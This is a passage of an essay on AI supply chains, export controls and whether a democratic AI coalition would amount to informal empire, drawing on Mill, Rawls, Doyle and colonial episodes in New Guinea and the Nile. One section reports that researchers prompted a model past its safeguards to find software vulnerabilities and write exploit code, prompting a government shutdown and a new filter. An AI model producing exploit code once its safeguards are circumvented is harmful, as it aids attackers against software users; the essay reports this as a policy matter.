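A user of a hosted model sends questions to a computer that the developer controls. With an open-weight model, the user can instead download the trained parameters and run them without the developer's permission. No one can switch off that copy, though the developer can decline to publish the next version. The user also still depends on chip suppliers.

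A simple formula helps to compare the layers. Let L be what a country loses in each month without a supply, T the number of months it needs to find a replacement, and R the number of months that its existing stock will last. If T is greater than R, the damage from a cut-off is

D = L × (T − R)

A government that considers only this damage will give in to a demand if complying would do less harm than D. Suppose L is 10 at every layer. A hosted model that takes one month to replace gives D = 10. A cloud service that takes a year to replace gives D = 120. Chips that take eight years to replace but last four give D = 480. These numbers are invented and leave out the value that old chips lose before they fail, but they illustrate why the supplier that can cut off supply fastest does not necessarily have the most power. A supplier can turn off a model in an afternoon, but it gains little leverage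 if its customers can use another one the next week.

A supplier that cuts off its customers also loses revenue and encourages them to look for other suppliers, so the threat may not be credible unless the supplier wants something badly.

### Tiers and packages

American policy has swung between rationing AI and promoting it. The Biden administration issued the "AI diffusion rule", which Howell's critics of American policy had in mind, in its last days in January 2025. The rule put eighteen close allies in a top tier with few restrictions, and put China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes in a bottom tier that could buy almost nothing. Most of the world, including India, Brazil, Israel, Switzerland and Poland, was in between. The government estimated that each of these middle-tier countries could import about 50,000 advanced chips over roughly three years, although small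 orders and approved companies had separate allowances.

A middle-tier government could double its national chip allowance by signing an agreement with Washington that aligned its export controls and technology security with American policy. The additional chips therefore came with a condition on its foreign policy. The rule also required approved cloud companies to keep at least three-quarters of their AI computing power in top-tier countries and put no more than 7 percent in any one middle-tier country.

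The rule would have brought the United States closer to Doyle's hegemony, in which the leading state decides much of other states' foreign policy. It wouldn't have created an empire, since it would have given the United States little control over their domestic affairs. But the rule never took full effect. On 13 May 2025, two days before companies had to comply with most of it, the Trump administration announced that it would withdraw the rule, saying among other things that the rule damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. The withdrawal is some evidence that these countries had bargaining power, or at least that American companies wanted to sell to them.

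In July 2025 President Trump ordered the government to create the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies can propose complete packages of technology for foreign buyers, including chips, servers, data systems, models, security measures and applications. The government can support the packages it selects with loans, guarantees and diplomatic help. One stated purpose is to reduce other countries' dependence on AI from America's adversaries.

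Buying a package is voluntary, and a country without the engineers to assemble its own system might welcome one. But a country that buys every layer from American companies gives the US government the legal power to interrupt all of them. If Kenya instead ran a Chinese or locally adapted model on American chips, the US government could stop its next order of chips but couldn't switch off the model.

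Packages may also create the local partners that Gallagher and Robinson described. A company that runs American data centres in Nairobi would have good commercial reasons to oppose any Kenyan law that put the contract at risk. Kenyans might still benefit from the data centres. Historians would later have trouble deciding whether Kenya had chosen its policy freely, as they do with Argentina.

### What foreign users lost in June 2026

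On Tuesday, 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model. Fable had strong safeguards and was for general use, while Mythos went to a small number of trusted organizations for defensive cybersecurity. Three days later, a US government directive barred every foreign national from both models. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the ban included foreigners inside the United States and the company's own foreign employees.

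Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality, so it disabled both models for everyone that day. The Associated Press report *Anthropic says it has taken its latest AI models offline* (ABC News, 2026) called the controls the government's most significant step so far to restrict access to the most advanced models. The controls came ten days after President Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary system for testing such models before release.

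The concern was a method of getting around Fable's safeguards. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that Amazon researchers had prompted the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic found that weaker models, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. Anthropic wanted its product back on sale when it gave this account, though it says that government testers agreed its safeguards were very strong. Anthropic also trained a new filter that blocked the method in over 99 percent of cases. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned worldwide the next day.

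Foreign users therefore lost access to Fable for nineteen days, after having it for three. They kept Anthropic's other models, including Claude Opus 4.8, and could still use those of other companies, so T in the formula was close to zero for most of them. A business that had rebuilt its software around Fable would have suffered more, but few could have done so between Tuesday and Friday.

Mythos users had a better reason to complain. The government allowed some American organizations to regain access on 26 June, but Anthropic was still arranging access for foreign partners on 30 June. A foreign organization defending its networks may have had to wait several days longer than an American one. Britain's AI Security Institute had helped test Fable's safeguards before release, but the directive made no exception for British citizens.

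The United States made no demands of foreign governments in the directive either. It did not tell France to change its tariffs or its China policy to get Fable back. Bove (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, described the two weeks of work with Anthropic as ensuring the model's "alignment" with American interests. This suggests whose interests would count in a future case, but it isn't an instruction to anyone abroad. The episode proved that the United States could cut off allies without notice, but not that it was using that power to govern them.

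European reactions focused on the power to cut off access. Euronews' *Europe reacts to Anthropic halting access to top AI models* (2026) quotes one in its headline, that the withdrawal was a "wake-up call". *Washington Could Defuse Europe's "Kill Switch" Fears* (Reiners, 2026) argues that it strengthened Europe's desire for its own AI. The EU and Britain announced measures to support domestic technology, but *Data dive* (Adshead, 2026) estimates the revenue gap they would have to close at $2 trillion. If Europe did develop good substitutes, the shutdown would have reduced American leverage in the long run.

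Americans lost Fable too, so enforcing the directive inconvenienced the government's own voters. Nationality checks could change that. The law firm Greenberg Traurig told companies to consider whether they needed controls to check AI users' nationality. Once such checks work, a government could cut off only foreigners, and it might be more willing to do so.

### Two AI empires?

The historian Niall Ferguson, the Oxford researcher Lisa Klaassen and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, applied the word "empire" to AI in Foreign Affairs in October 2026. They argue that the United States and China have each built a new kind of empire that extends over knowledge as well as territory and trade. According to the summary in Infobae's *China, Estados Unidos y la carrera por un nuevo tipo de imperio* (2026), the two powers can set the terms of future scientific progress because they control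 models, chips, infrastructure and capital.

虎嗅网's long Chinese translation of the essay, *谷歌前CEO与斯坦福学者联合撰文* (2026), gives their reasoning. For about forty years, software escaped the logic of empire because anyone could copy it at almost no cost. AI has made scarcity important again, since better models need more energy, minerals, chips and money. Only a few companies in two countries can afford to develop frontier models. Everyone else uses models they can't inspect, through connections that a company could reprice or shut off overnight. Poorer countries also supply minerals and cheap data-labelling labour, then buy back the finished product at a markup. The essay compares this arrangement to a plantation economy.

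Ferguson and his co-authors compare chips and models to the coaling stations, canals and telegraph cables on which British power rested. They think the centre can open and close these new chokepoints at will. They also expect the empires to be fragile, because they think a great power can afford any two of technological leadership, worldwide commitments and generous welfare, but hardly all three. In 2024 the United States already spent more on interest (about $881 billion) than on defence (about $874 billion).

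The essay defines an empire as a power whose authority extends over large territories and populations without their explicit consent, and adds that the centre commands and the periphery obeys. But its evidence is mostly about dependence. It says that the two powers can make other countries dependent without coercing them. A dependent country doesn't always obey, however. A power that can deny it something can command it only if it would rather comply than go without. For example, within hours of declaring war on Germany in August 1914, Britain sent a ship to cut the German telegraph cables in the English Channel. This hurt Germany but didn't bring it under British rule.

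The Chinese publisher objects in its introduction that calling China an empire reflects Western ideological bias. China's government would reject the label, but so would the American government, and the test should be the same for both. A country that ran Chinese models in Huawei data centres would depend on Beijing for parts, repairs and new versions in much the same way.

*The Two Empires of AI*, by the British Conservative politician Tom Tugendhat and Christopher Ahlberg, defines AI sovereignty as the ability to design, train, operate and secure foundational AI systems, which access to someone else's tools doesn't provide. This is a useful measure of self-sufficiency, but it would make nearly every country a dependency. Most countries can't build a passenger jet either, and they still run their own foreign policies.

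### Other sources of supply

Open-weight models are the best evidence against a monopoly at the model layer. The best ones, including Moonshot's Kimi models, are Chinese, and in late 2026 they were only a few months behind the best closed models on public sale. A government that lost access to every closed American model could therefore switch to an open one. The gap might be dangerous during a cyberattack, but it would be tolerable for running schools or a tax office.

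This alternative may not last. Moonshot could keep its next model closed, or the Chinese government could forbid it to publish one. Anthropic also argues that Chinese laboratories keep up with American ones partly by training on American models' answers. If that is right, the alternative partly depends on the American models it is meant to replace. If the coalition's advocates stopped this copying, third countries would have a worse substitute, and so less power to refuse American terms.

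Some coalition members can also interrupt the supply. The Dutch company ASML alone makes the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the most advanced chips, and TSMC in Taiwan manufactures most of those chips. American AI companies would stop growing if they lost access to either one. Watt, an economist replying to the Foreign Affairs essay, notes that it barely mentions Europe, and asks whether Europe could keep or develop chokeholds of its own so that its dependence on AI doesn't become a fatal weakness.

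Such chokepoints are difficult to use against Washington. ASML's machines contain American parts, including a light source that an ASML subsidiary makes in San Diego, so the United States could retaliate by withholding them. Taiwan relies on American weapons, so it would risk its own defence. So far the chokepoints have mostly served American policy. In 2019, after American pressure, the Dutch government withheld a licence for ASML to ship an extreme-ultraviolet machine to China. It may have agreed with the American reasons, and Dutch ministers have insisted that they make their own security assessments. The ability to refuse would still matter in bargaining over a coalition's rules.

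Most countries have nothing comparable. Mutual dependence among the rich members of a coalition may protect them but do nothing for countries that only buy, much as borrowing from London had different results for the United States and Egypt.

### When dependence would become control

The clearest recent case of supply changing policy comes from the United Arab Emirates. G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi whose chairman is the country's national security adviser, had close links with Chinese suppliers, and American officials worried that technology would leak to China through the company. In late 2023 its chief executive said G42 was phasing out Chinese hardware because it could not work fully with both China and the United States. In April 2024 Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 under an agreement that included assurances to the American and Emirati governments.

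The G42 case passes the test that Platt's objection requires. G42 would probably have kept its Chinese equipment if it had not needed American chips, so American power changed the decision. But the change affected one part of the Emirates' external relations, and G42 received a lot in return. The Emirates continued to trade with China and govern themselves as before. In Doyle's terms, this is dependence, with a small degree of hegemony in one field.

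Dependence on an AI supplier would become control if the supplier's demands spread beyond the technology itself. A supplier might first ask a country to keep chips away from China, then ask for a vote at the United Nations, a lighter law on AI, or a change of minister. If the country complied each time because its hospitals, banks and armed forces could not run without the supply, the supplier would in effect be deciding the country's foreign and domestic policy. That would be informal empire by Doyle's definition, even if the country had signed nothing. If the country refused a demand and the supplier accepted the refusal, that would be good evidence that the relationship had not gone that far.

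A coalition could make this slide less likely by writing down in advance what a supplier may ask for and when it may cut a member off. For example, members could have the right to receive a year's notice and to keep running the last version of any model they had built into public services. They could also remain free to use open-weight models from outside the coalition. Without that freedom, joining would take away the alternative that lets a member refuse a supplier's demands.

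## Who may decide for other nations: regime type and civilizational rank

A government that wants to decide for foreigners needs a reason why its judgement should count for more than theirs, and the power to cut off their country's chips is not such a reason. Victorian liberals appealed to civilization, and held that advanced peoples could decide for backward ones. Advocates of an AI coalition instead sort states by regime type, chiefly by whether they are democracies or autocracies. Sorting by regime type avoids some of the worst features of ranking by civilization, but it is much less clear that it gives one nation authority over another.

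### Mill's exception

John Stuart Mill stated the Victorian view with unusual care. In *On Liberty* (1859), he argued that society may use force against an adult only to prevent harm to others, never for that adult's own good. He made an exception for children and for "backward states of society". He wrote that the principle of liberty did not apply until people could improve through "free and equal discussion", and that until then despotism was a legitimate way to govern "barbarians", provided it aimed at their improvement and achieved it.

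The argument has four premises:

1. Liberty is valuable because people improve through free discussion.
2. Some peoples cannot yet improve in this way.
3. A more civilized people can improve them by governing them.
4. It governs them for that purpose and succeeds.

The second premise was already doubtful in India's case when Mill joined the East India Company in 1823. That year the Company's government in Calcutta began requiring newspapers to have licenses. The reformer Rammohan Roy and several other Bengalis petitioned against the rule, arguing that a free press helped rulers learn of their mistakes. They were trying to improve their government through discussion, which the Company was making harder.

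Two years after *On Liberty*, Mill divided Britain's large dependencies into two classes in *Of the Government of Dependencies by a Free State*, a chapter of *Considerations on Representative Government* (1861). He considered Canada and Australia "ripe for" representative government. India, he thought, was "still at a great distance" from it and needed good despots, whom a civilized nation ought to be able to supply without interruption. He took the fourth premise seriously, and called rulers who did not even aim at improvement "selfish usurpers".

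Mill named no test that Indians could pass to show they were ready, and no judge except the ruling country. The same chapter gives good reasons to distrust that country's judgment. Foreign rulers depend on local people for information, don't know whom to believe, and are "prone to think that the servilely submissive are the trustworthy". A ruler with this habit will mistake obedience for good sense and criticism for immaturity, and so may underestimate the people most capable of free discussion.

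Parliament later wrote this arrangement into law. In the preamble to the Government of India Act of 1919, it promised gradual progress towards self-government but reserved "the time and manner of each advance" to itself. When the British government appointed a commission in 1927 to assess India's progress, all seven members were British.

### What changes with regime type

Regime type describes a country's institutions and implies nothing about what its people are capable of. Korea was one country until 1945. The South is now a democracy and the North a dictatorship, and the level of civilization Koreans had reached cannot explain the difference.

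Institutions can also change quickly. *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs* (Doyle, 1983) listed the states that had counted as liberal since the eighteenth century. Portugal joins the list in 1976 and Spain in 1978, each within a few years of the end of a dictatorship, while Chile and Uruguay drop off it in 1973. Countries did not have to spend generations under tutelage to qualify, and the criterion does not rank races.

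Judging nations by regime type also treats consent differently from judging them by civilizational rank. Mill asked whether a people was fit to give consent, whereas a believer in democracy assumes the people are fit and asks whether their government has their consent. Amodei writes about the Chinese people in this way. He thinks they are the most likely victims of their government's use of AI for repression, and adds that they "have no voice" in what the government does.

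Arguments about regime type can still rank governments by stage of history. In the same January 2026 essay, Amodei suggests that autocracy may be "simply not a form of government that people can accept" once powerful AI exists, much as feudalism became unworkable with the industrial revolution. He presents this as a stronger version of his position and does not clearly commit to it. Like Mill, he would be treating some forms of government as out of date, but because of the technology, not the maturity of any people. Autocrats have had to rely on people to carry out their orders, most of whom will refuse to do some things, and powerful AI would remove that check.

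Amodei also did not go as far as Mill on a similar problem. Mill would have thought it wrong to coerce the English, but not Indians. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei worried that the people "least able to make good decisions" might refuse AI and fall further behind, but he still thought it wrong to coerce them.

### What an election authorizes

American voters can authorize their government to act for Americans but not for Indonesians, just as the shareholders of one company can't appoint the directors of another. Regime type is a more attractive criterion than civilization because of the consent of the governed, but that same principle limits how a coalition can use the criterion.

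Mill wrote that governing a country under responsibility to its own people and governing it under responsibility to another people are "two very different things", and he called the second despotism. He doubted that the despotism of twenty million people was necessarily better than that of one. On this reasoning, a Britain with perfect elections would still have ruled India despotically. Mill concluded that Parliament should leave India to expert administrators, though he could have concluded instead that Indians should govern it.

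Elections may even make a government worse at deciding for foreigners. Suppose a coalition has enough spare computing power to speed up the development of either a cancer drug that its own citizens want or a malaria drug that would save more lives in Africa. A leader who chose the malaria drug might lose the next election, and the Africans it saved could not vote for that leader.

Regime type gives the coalition no special standing to decide for outsiders that are also democracies. Indonesia, for example, elects its president, so if the coalition wants to set terms for Indonesia, it needs another justification, such as a danger that Indonesian policy creates for other countries.

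Advocates can reply that many of the governments they would overrule don't represent their people either. This is a good answer to a dictator who complains that the coalition has ignored his nation's wishes, but it doesn't make the coalition his people's representative. If a man seizes his family's bank account, his neighbours don't gain the right to spend the money. They may still refuse to sell him a gun, since that doesn't require them to speak for the family.

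A coalition can refuse to sell surveillance systems to a dictator without claiming to represent anyone but its own members. It needs a further argument when the refusal also hurts the people it wants to protect, as a ban that covered hospital computers would. The all-affected principle would give those people a say in the decision, but neither their ruler nor the coalition is offering them one.

Protecting a country also does not give the protector full authority to decide for it. Canada and Australia governed themselves at home, but Britain could take them into a war without consulting them. Mill thought that Britain's promise to defend them did not fully make up for their lack of a say in that decision, except where a colony was too weak to do without protection. To compensate, he wanted Britain to open every office in the empire to colonists on equal terms. NATO has a modest custom of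 this kind, in which the supreme commander in Europe has always been an American and the secretary general a European.

### Rawls on decent peoples

Mill expected backward societies to become liberal eventually. John Rawls, the most influential liberal philosopher of the late twentieth century, thought that liberals should be able to live with some non-liberal societies indefinitely. In *The Law of Peoples* (1999), he asked which societies a liberal people should treat as equals, and included some that he called "decent". A decent people need not hold competitive elections, but it has to meet several conditions:

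- It has no aggressive aims abroad.
- Its laws secure basic human rights, including life, freedom from slavery and some liberty of conscience.
- Its judges and officials sincerely believe that the law serves the common good.
- Its government consults every group in society, permits dissent, and gives dissenters a serious answer.

Rawls imagined a country called Kazanistan, where only Muslims can hold the highest offices but people of other faiths may practise their religion without fear. He thought that liberal peoples should accept Kazanistan as a member of international society in good standing, rather than just leave it alone, and should not use sanctions to make it liberal. He believed that a decent people deserved the chance to reform in its own way, and that contempt from outside would only make it bitter.

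Rawls even thought it unreasonable for a liberal government to offer other countries subsidies as an incentive to become more liberal. This counts against Amodei's 2024 plan, which offered countries the benefits of AI in exchange for supporting a strategy to promote democracy. It counts much less against the standard on repression in Amodei's June 2026 essay, because Rawls's hypothetical Kazanistan could reject AI-powered tyranny without changing who may hold office.

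Rawls did not extend this tolerance to "outlaw states", which attack others or violate human rights. China would fail his condition on human rights because it has interned large numbers of Uyghurs, regardless of its foreign policy.

Some liberals think Rawls tolerated too much. The philosopher Kok-Chor Tan argues in *Toleration, Diversity, and Global Justice* (2000) that liberals at home tolerate non-liberal ways of life only within a liberal political order. A church may exclude women from the priesthood, for example, but a liberal state would not let it exclude them from parliament. Rawls asks liberals to tolerate non-liberal politics abroad, and dissenters inside the decent society suffer for it. This objection is serious, but it doesn't justify a coalition in coercing Kazanistan, because one can judge a government unjust, and say so publicly, without having the right to force it to change.

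Powerful AI could also undermine Rawls's case for patience with decent societies, which relies on their ability to reform themselves. If their rulers could use AI to find and stop every reform movement, patience would accomplish nothing. This is a good reason to ask Kazanistan to limit surveillance, but a weaker reason to demand elections, since those limits might be enough to keep reform possible.

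### Defending, making rules and changing regimes

How much authority a coalition needs depends on what it wants to do. It might claim a right to defend itself, to set rules for the world, or to change how other countries are governed. Amodei's writings contain statements of all three kinds.

| Claim | What would justify it | Amodei's statements |
|---|---|---|
| Defence | A real threat, and a response in proportion to it | Democracies should help Ukraine and Taiwan (January 2026); coalition members should defend one another (June 2026) |
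| Global rules | The agreement of those who must follow them, or a danger that crosses borders | Democracies should "set the terms" on which powerful AI enters the world (2024); some uses of AI for repression should count as crimes against humanity (January 2026) |
| Regime change | An invitation from the people concerned, or a wrong too grave to wait for one | Countries should receive benefits for supporting a strategy to promote democracy (2024); intelligence services should "disrupt and degrade autocracies from the inside" (January 2026) |

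The right of self-defence has little to do with regime type. Vietnam's one-party government has it too, and a dictatorship that built AI-guided drones out of fear of the coalition would be appealing to the same right. Amodei wants democracies to "match and outclass" the autocracies militarily. To justify outclassing them, he needs to show that parity would be too dangerous and that democracies would use superiority better than their rivals would.

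Claims about democracies setting rules for AI vary in scope. In 2024, Amodei gave two reasons why democracies needed to set the terms for powerful AI. The first, to avoid being overpowered, is defensive. The second, to prevent human rights abuses inside authoritarian countries, extends to the internal affairs of states that may threaten nobody else. Anthropic wrote more generally in May 2026 that democracies "can shape the rules and norms" for AI.

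Drexel (2026), in *Three Models of Sino-American Competition for the Soul of AI*, quotes the former senator Kyrsten Sinema, who wanted to make sure that "American values are the values of the world". Drexel wants the United States to work out what democratic AI should be like and then spread it through its products. He points out that Chinese regulations already require AI systems to "uphold core socialist values". A Kenyan who uses either country's models therefore gets values that somebody else chose. This is closer to persuasion than to rule as long as she can switch models or alter the one she has.

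Amodei's remark about weakening autocracies from within could refer to sabotaging a hostile state's weapons or to overthrowing its government, and he doesn't say which. He may mean only sabotage, since the remark comes in a passage about helping democracies under attack. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* goes further and reports that he considers the tools he rejects at home legitimate against foreign autocracies. That is doubtful at least for propaganda, because he wrote in 2024 that democracies probably didn't need to deliver any, only to counter malicious attacks and keep information flowing.

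He did hope that information would bring dictators down. He imagined giving everyone an AI adviser that governments could not block and that was as skilled as Srđa Popović, an activist who helped topple the Yugoslav president Slobodan Milošević.

Mill would probably have allowed the adviser but not the use of force. In *A Few Words on Non-Intervention* (1859), he opposed wars to free other civilized nations from their own rulers, because a people that had not won its own freedom would be unlikely to keep it. In *On Liberty*, he wrote that although he disliked the polygamy of the Mormons of Utah, he knew of no right of any community "to force another to be civilized", at least while those suffering under the other community's laws did not ask for help. Critics could send missionaries. Mill denied India the protection he gave Utah because he assigned India a lower civilizational rank. Advocates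 who replace civilization with regime type have given up that ranking, and with it Mill's reason for denying the protection to anyone.

Regime change also conflicts with the coalition's other aims. *Amodei’s AI Plan To Democratize China* describes the coalition first using AI's benefits to persuade autocracies to stop competing, then using AI to defeat their censorship and help democratize them. If Chinese leaders read the plan this way, they would expect to give up their means of resistance and then lose power anyway.

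Under Atoms for Peace, the precedent Amodei cites, recipients had to promise less than they would under his proposal. They agreed to use the technology peacefully but did not have to support democracy at home or abroad. The United States supplied a research reactor to the Shah's Iran on these terms.

### Whether democracies behave better abroad

Even if regime type confers no authority, it might be good evidence of how a state will use its power. Doyle compared his list of liberal states with a list of international wars since 1817. The liberal states had fought many wars against nonliberal states, but those with secure constitutions had never fought one another. The apparent exceptions were minor. Peru and Ecuador fought when one of them had been liberal for no more than three years, and Lebanon seems to have sent a few jets into Israel in 1967.

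Doyle suggested that liberal states respect one another because each sees the others as representing free citizens. Trade and travel between these states then give many people a reason to keep the peace.

Later research supports the main finding. In *Robustness of Empirical Evidence for the Democratic Peace* (2021), Kosuke Imai and James Lo calculated that another shared trait, such as wealth or alliances, would have to be 47 times more common among pairs of democracies than among other pairs of states to explain why democracies don't fight each other. *The Influence of Democracy on International Peace* (2025), a review from Stanford University's Democracy Action Lab, also concludes that democracy is a primary cause of peace between similarly democratic states.

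This evidence concerns pairs of democracies and doesn't show that democracies are peaceful towards everyone. Doyle (1983), in *Kant, Liberal Legacies, and Foreign Affairs, Part 2*, argued that the principles which keep the peace among liberal states can make their relations with other states worse. Liberals see a government that coerces its own people as an aggressor at home and expect it to be one abroad. During the Cold War, they saw a Soviet refusal to negotiate as a plot and an offer to negotiate as a more cunning one. Partly for this reason, the United States took ten years to exploit the split between the Soviet Union and China. Doyle called this failing "imprudent vehemence", a phrase from David Hume. He added that liberal interventions in weaker countries had often failed in their aim of creating liberal societies.

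Other researchers have found democracies less belligerent. Doyle cites the political scientist R. J. Rummel, who found that the freest states were less likely than others to engage in any conflict between 1946 and 1980. Doyle's own survey began in the 1790s, so it included the wars of liberal empires, and Rummel seems to have defined a free state more narrowly. The BTI Project, which tracks political change around the world, also describes democracies as generally less inclined to use violence, pointing to the Global Peace Index, where Iceland, Ireland and Austria do very well. These scores are poor evidence about a superpower, because small countries have little capacity to conquer others.

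American conduct in 2026 is more relevant. On 3 January American troops flew into Caracas and seized President Nicolás Maduro. Dartmouth's *Strength Over Peace* (2026) reports that President Trump had also bombed two countries and sunk several ships in the Caribbean within about two months. The United States and Israel then killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei. In *Trump Is Waging One Big War Against the Rest of the World* (The New Republic, 2026), Guyer argues that these actions make more sense together than separately. He also complains that Congress did little to assert itself over Venezuela, which matters because coalition advocates rely on legislatures to restrain what elected leaders do with AI.

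Neither Venezuela nor Iran was a democracy, so these attacks are consistent with the democratic peace and fit Doyle's account of how liberal states treat the rest of the world. The American threat to seize Greenland, which Current Affairs mentions, is harder to reconcile with his theory. Greenland belongs to Denmark, a democracy and NATO ally, and Doyle found that liberal states regard even threats of war against one another as illegitimate.

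For a democratic member of the coalition, then, regime type is fairly good evidence that its partners will not attack it. It offers little reassurance to a non-democracy outside the coalition, which would learn more from how the leading members have treated similar states. In *Why They Don't Fight*, Doyle (2024) still thought the democratic peace had endured, but he also discussed the potential for a new cold war. A coalition that admitted only democracies would exclude the states toward which, on his account, liberal restraint tends to fail.

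### Who certifies a democracy

Even a careful scholar has trouble deciding which states are democracies. Doyle called his list "approximate". To qualify, a state needed a market economy, independence, legal rights for its citizens, and a representative government that had lasted at least three years. It could qualify even if only 30 percent of men could vote, as long as women got the vote within a generation of demanding it. He included Switzerland throughout, although Swiss women petitioned for the vote in 1929 and did not get it nationally until 1971. He counted Mexico as liberal from 1928, although one party held the presidency from 1929 to 2000.

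Researchers still disagree about what counts as a democracy. The World (2021) reports that studies of the democratic peace have used different definitions of democracy and often reached different conclusions. In 2021 the V-Dem Institute in Sweden classified India as an "electoral autocracy", while the Economist Intelligence Unit called it a "flawed democracy". A coalition could therefore admit or exclude India, the world's most populous country, depending on which classification it used.

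Scholars can set hard cases aside, but a coalition has to admit or exclude each country, and its leading state has interests besides democracy. Portugal was a dictatorship when it co-founded NATO in 1949, but the alliance wanted air bases in the Azores. In 2021 the Biden administration invited about 110 governments to a Summit for Democracy, including Angola, Iraq and the Democratic Republic of Congo, all of which the American organization Freedom House rated "not free". It did not invite Hungary or Singapore. Pax Silica, which does not call itself a union of democracies, has admitted Qatar and the United Arab Emirates.

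A coalition that admits friendly autocracies and excludes unfriendly ones is selecting for friendship, so it can't claim that the consent of the governed distinguishes its members from the countries it excludes. There may still be sound reasons to admit a friendly autocracy, including that its people would benefit.

Amodei's standard on repression offers a way around the problem, because a judge could check whether a government buys bulk data about its citizens without deciding whether the country is a democracy. The judge would have to be independent of the leading members. The European Court of Human Rights comes close to being such a judge. In 2021 it ruled that Britain's system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated the rights to privacy and free expression, although Britain had helped found the court's parent organization. The court could rule against Britain because Britain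 had accepted its authority. The United States signed the American Convention on Human Rights in 1977 but has never ratified it or accepted the jurisdiction of the court that enforces it.

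## "If we do not, a worse power will"

A coalition that has no authority over other nations can still claim that it must act because a worse power will if it doesn't. Ferry made this argument when he asked whether France should leave Tunisia to others, and President McKinley reportedly used a version of it to justify keeping the Philippines. It may be the best argument for an AI coalition, since it doesn't depend on Americans being wise or generous, only on the alternative being worse.

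The argument works if four conditions hold:

1. The rival would really act if we held back.
2. Its action would be worse than ours for the people affected, and not only for us.
3. Our acting first does not provoke the rival or hurry it along.
4. No third course would keep the rival out at a lower cost.

Politicians who use the argument tend to focus on the first condition and assume the others hold. Even the first is hard to judge at the time, as the premier of Queensland found in 1883.

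### Queensland and New Guinea

The Dutch claimed the western half of New Guinea, but no European power had claimed the east. Queensland, a self-governing British colony across the narrow Torres Strait, feared that Germany would. Overlack, in *Queensland's Annexation of Papua*, describes how little it took to cause alarm. In November 1882 a German newspaper urged Germany to annex the island, and the Sydney Morning Herald reprinted the article. On 18 March 1883 a German warship left Sydney. Two days later Queensland's premier, Thomas McIlwraith, ordered the magistrate Henry Chester to take possession of everything east of the Dutch border. Chester raised the British flag at Port Moresby on 4 April, before thirteen Europeans and about 200 Papuans.

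McIlwraith had not waited for London's permission. According to Hansard, the record of parliamentary debates, the colonial secretary, Lord Derby, told the House of Lords that he had learned of the annexation from the newspapers. Derby knew of no foreign government that intended to settle there. Lord Carnarvon, a former colonial secretary, added that Germany had disclaimed any such intention in 1876. In July Derby refused to approve Queensland's annexation.

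McIlwraith was partly right about the Germans. When Chester raised his flag, some well-connected Germans had a plan for New Guinea, but their government had declined to back it. The historian Kees van Dijk explains in *Germany Enters the Colonial Race*, a chapter of *Pacific Strife*, that the banker Adolph von Hansemann had proposed in 1880, in a memorandum Bismarck requested, that Germany take north-eastern New Guinea and the nearby islands. But the Reichstag had just voted down a subsidy for German business in Samoa, and in February 1881 Bismarck's government told Hansemann to expect only naval and consular protection. Hansemann and his partners carried on in secret and founded a New Guinea consortium in 1882.

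Bismarck changed his mind in 1884. He took South West Africa, Togo and Cameroon under German protection, and on 20 August he promised the New Guinea company the same support. Overlack writes that Britain's protectorate over the south coast, declared on 6 November, prompted Germany to declare its own a month later. But van Dijk's next chapter, *The New Guinea Protectorates*, dates the first official German flag-raising in the islands to 3 November, three days before the British ceremony. Queensland's annexation the year before had, if anything, slowed the Germans, because the bankers shelved their preparations in response and resumed them only in 1884.

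Queensland may still have provoked Germany indirectly. Overlack describes a "vicious circle" in which Australian demands for annexation frightened German traders, who then asked Berlin for protection. Alexander Stuart, the premier of New South Wales, saw this danger in August 1883, when he wrote that he could not say any foreign power was about to take New Guinea but feared that the attention it was getting would cause one to do so. He also told McIlwraith that he had offered Derby strong feelings instead of proof. But Overlack attributes Bismarck's decision to domestic and European considerations, and Bismarck was also taking colonies in Africa in 1884, so he would probably have taken this one anyway. Queensland seems to have delayed the Germans at first and later, at most, to have given them one more reason to act.

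The Germans did not want the part of New Guinea that Queensland was most worried about. McIlwraith's government feared a hostile navy on the south coast, facing Torres Strait. Hansemann wanted the north, and his expedition had instructions to keep away from the south to avoid enraging the Australians. Bismarck was content to leave the south to Britain, and the two governments agreed on a boundary in 1885. They might have agreed earlier if the British government had asked Bismarck in 1883 what he wanted.

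Queensland could not easily claim that it would treat the Papuans better than Germany would. Its sugar planters wanted Pacific labourers, and Derby suspected that this was one reason for the annexation, though McIlwraith denied it. In the month Chester raised the flag, the captain of a recruiting ship licensed by Queensland burned down a German trading station whose agent had forbidden him to recruit. The Germans were no gentler. After islanders killed the crew of a German schooner, a gunboat failed to find the culprits and burned houses, canoes and crops as a warning. Nobody asked the Papuans which power they preferred, or whether they wanted either. At the British ceremonies in November 1884, about fifty chiefs received a proclamation printed in English and some boiled rice with brown sugar.

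### The race for the Nile

*Africa and the Victorians* (1961), by Robinson and Gallagher with Alice Denny, explains British expansion in East Africa mainly by fear of rivals. As Gjersø summarizes their theory in *Britain and the Scramble for East Africa* (2016), Britain needed Egypt because the route to India ran through it, and needed Uganda because the Nile, on which Egypt depended, rose there. On this theory, a rival that controlled the source might threaten both Egypt and the route to India.

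Egypt depended on the Nile. *The Aspect of Water Supplies in the British Policy towards Egypt* (Mazanec, 2019) describes how the country paid its foreign creditors largely by exporting cotton, which needs regular watering. By the early 1890s Egypt was close to using all the water it could store. In 1893 a French engineer, Victor Prompt, lectured on controlling the river with dams far upstream. The historian William Langer wrote that Prompt's theory became "a sort of nightmare to the English".

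France did intend to move towards the upper Nile. Field's *Fashoda Through French Eyes*, which draws on French diplomatic documents, describes three missions that ministers approved in 1893, 1894 and 1895. According to a question in Hansard from February 1895, the explorer Pierre de Brazza had said openly that only access to the Nile valley from the south would let France settle the Egyptian question to its advantage. Britain had occupied Egypt "temporarily" in 1882 and would not name a date for leaving. The French hoped that a post on the Nile would force it to negotiate.

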